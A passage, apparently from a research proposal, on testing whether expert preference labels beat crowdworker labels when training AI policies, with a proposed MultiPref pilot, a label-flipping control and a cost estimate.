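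The shape of the curves would show whether experts only make fewer random errors than crowdworkers or also avoid mistakes that crowdworkers share. If experts only make fewer random errors, their curve is the crowd's curve shifted towards smaller datasets by a constant factor, and that factor is the price multiple worth paying for expert labels. If crowdworkers share mistakes, their curve flattens out below the experts' curve. Randomly flipping a known share of the expert labels would provide a control. If policies trained on the flipped labels match those trained on crowd labels at the same rate of disagreement with the experts, the crowd's errors are effectively random.

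The judges should include lay people and experts, none of whom labelled the training data, because each group may favour a policy trained to its own standard. Each combination needs several training runs because chance differences between runs can be larger than the effect of doubling the data.

MultiPref would suit a pilot because every pair has two crowd and two expert labels. *ResponseRank* trained on fractions of it and warns that drawing comparisons one at a time can leave an annotator with a single label, so the smaller datasets should include all or none of each annotator's comparisons. Testing two label sources at three dataset sizes, with three runs of each combination, would require 18 policies. Detecting a 52% win rate reliably takes about 4,900 judgements per policy, or 88,000 in all. At the prices above, these would cost about $32,000 if the answers are short and $185,000 if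 they are long and difficult. With fewer than 10,000 pairs, the pilot could detect a large advantage for expert labels, but would probably need new labels to show whether the crowd's curve flattens.
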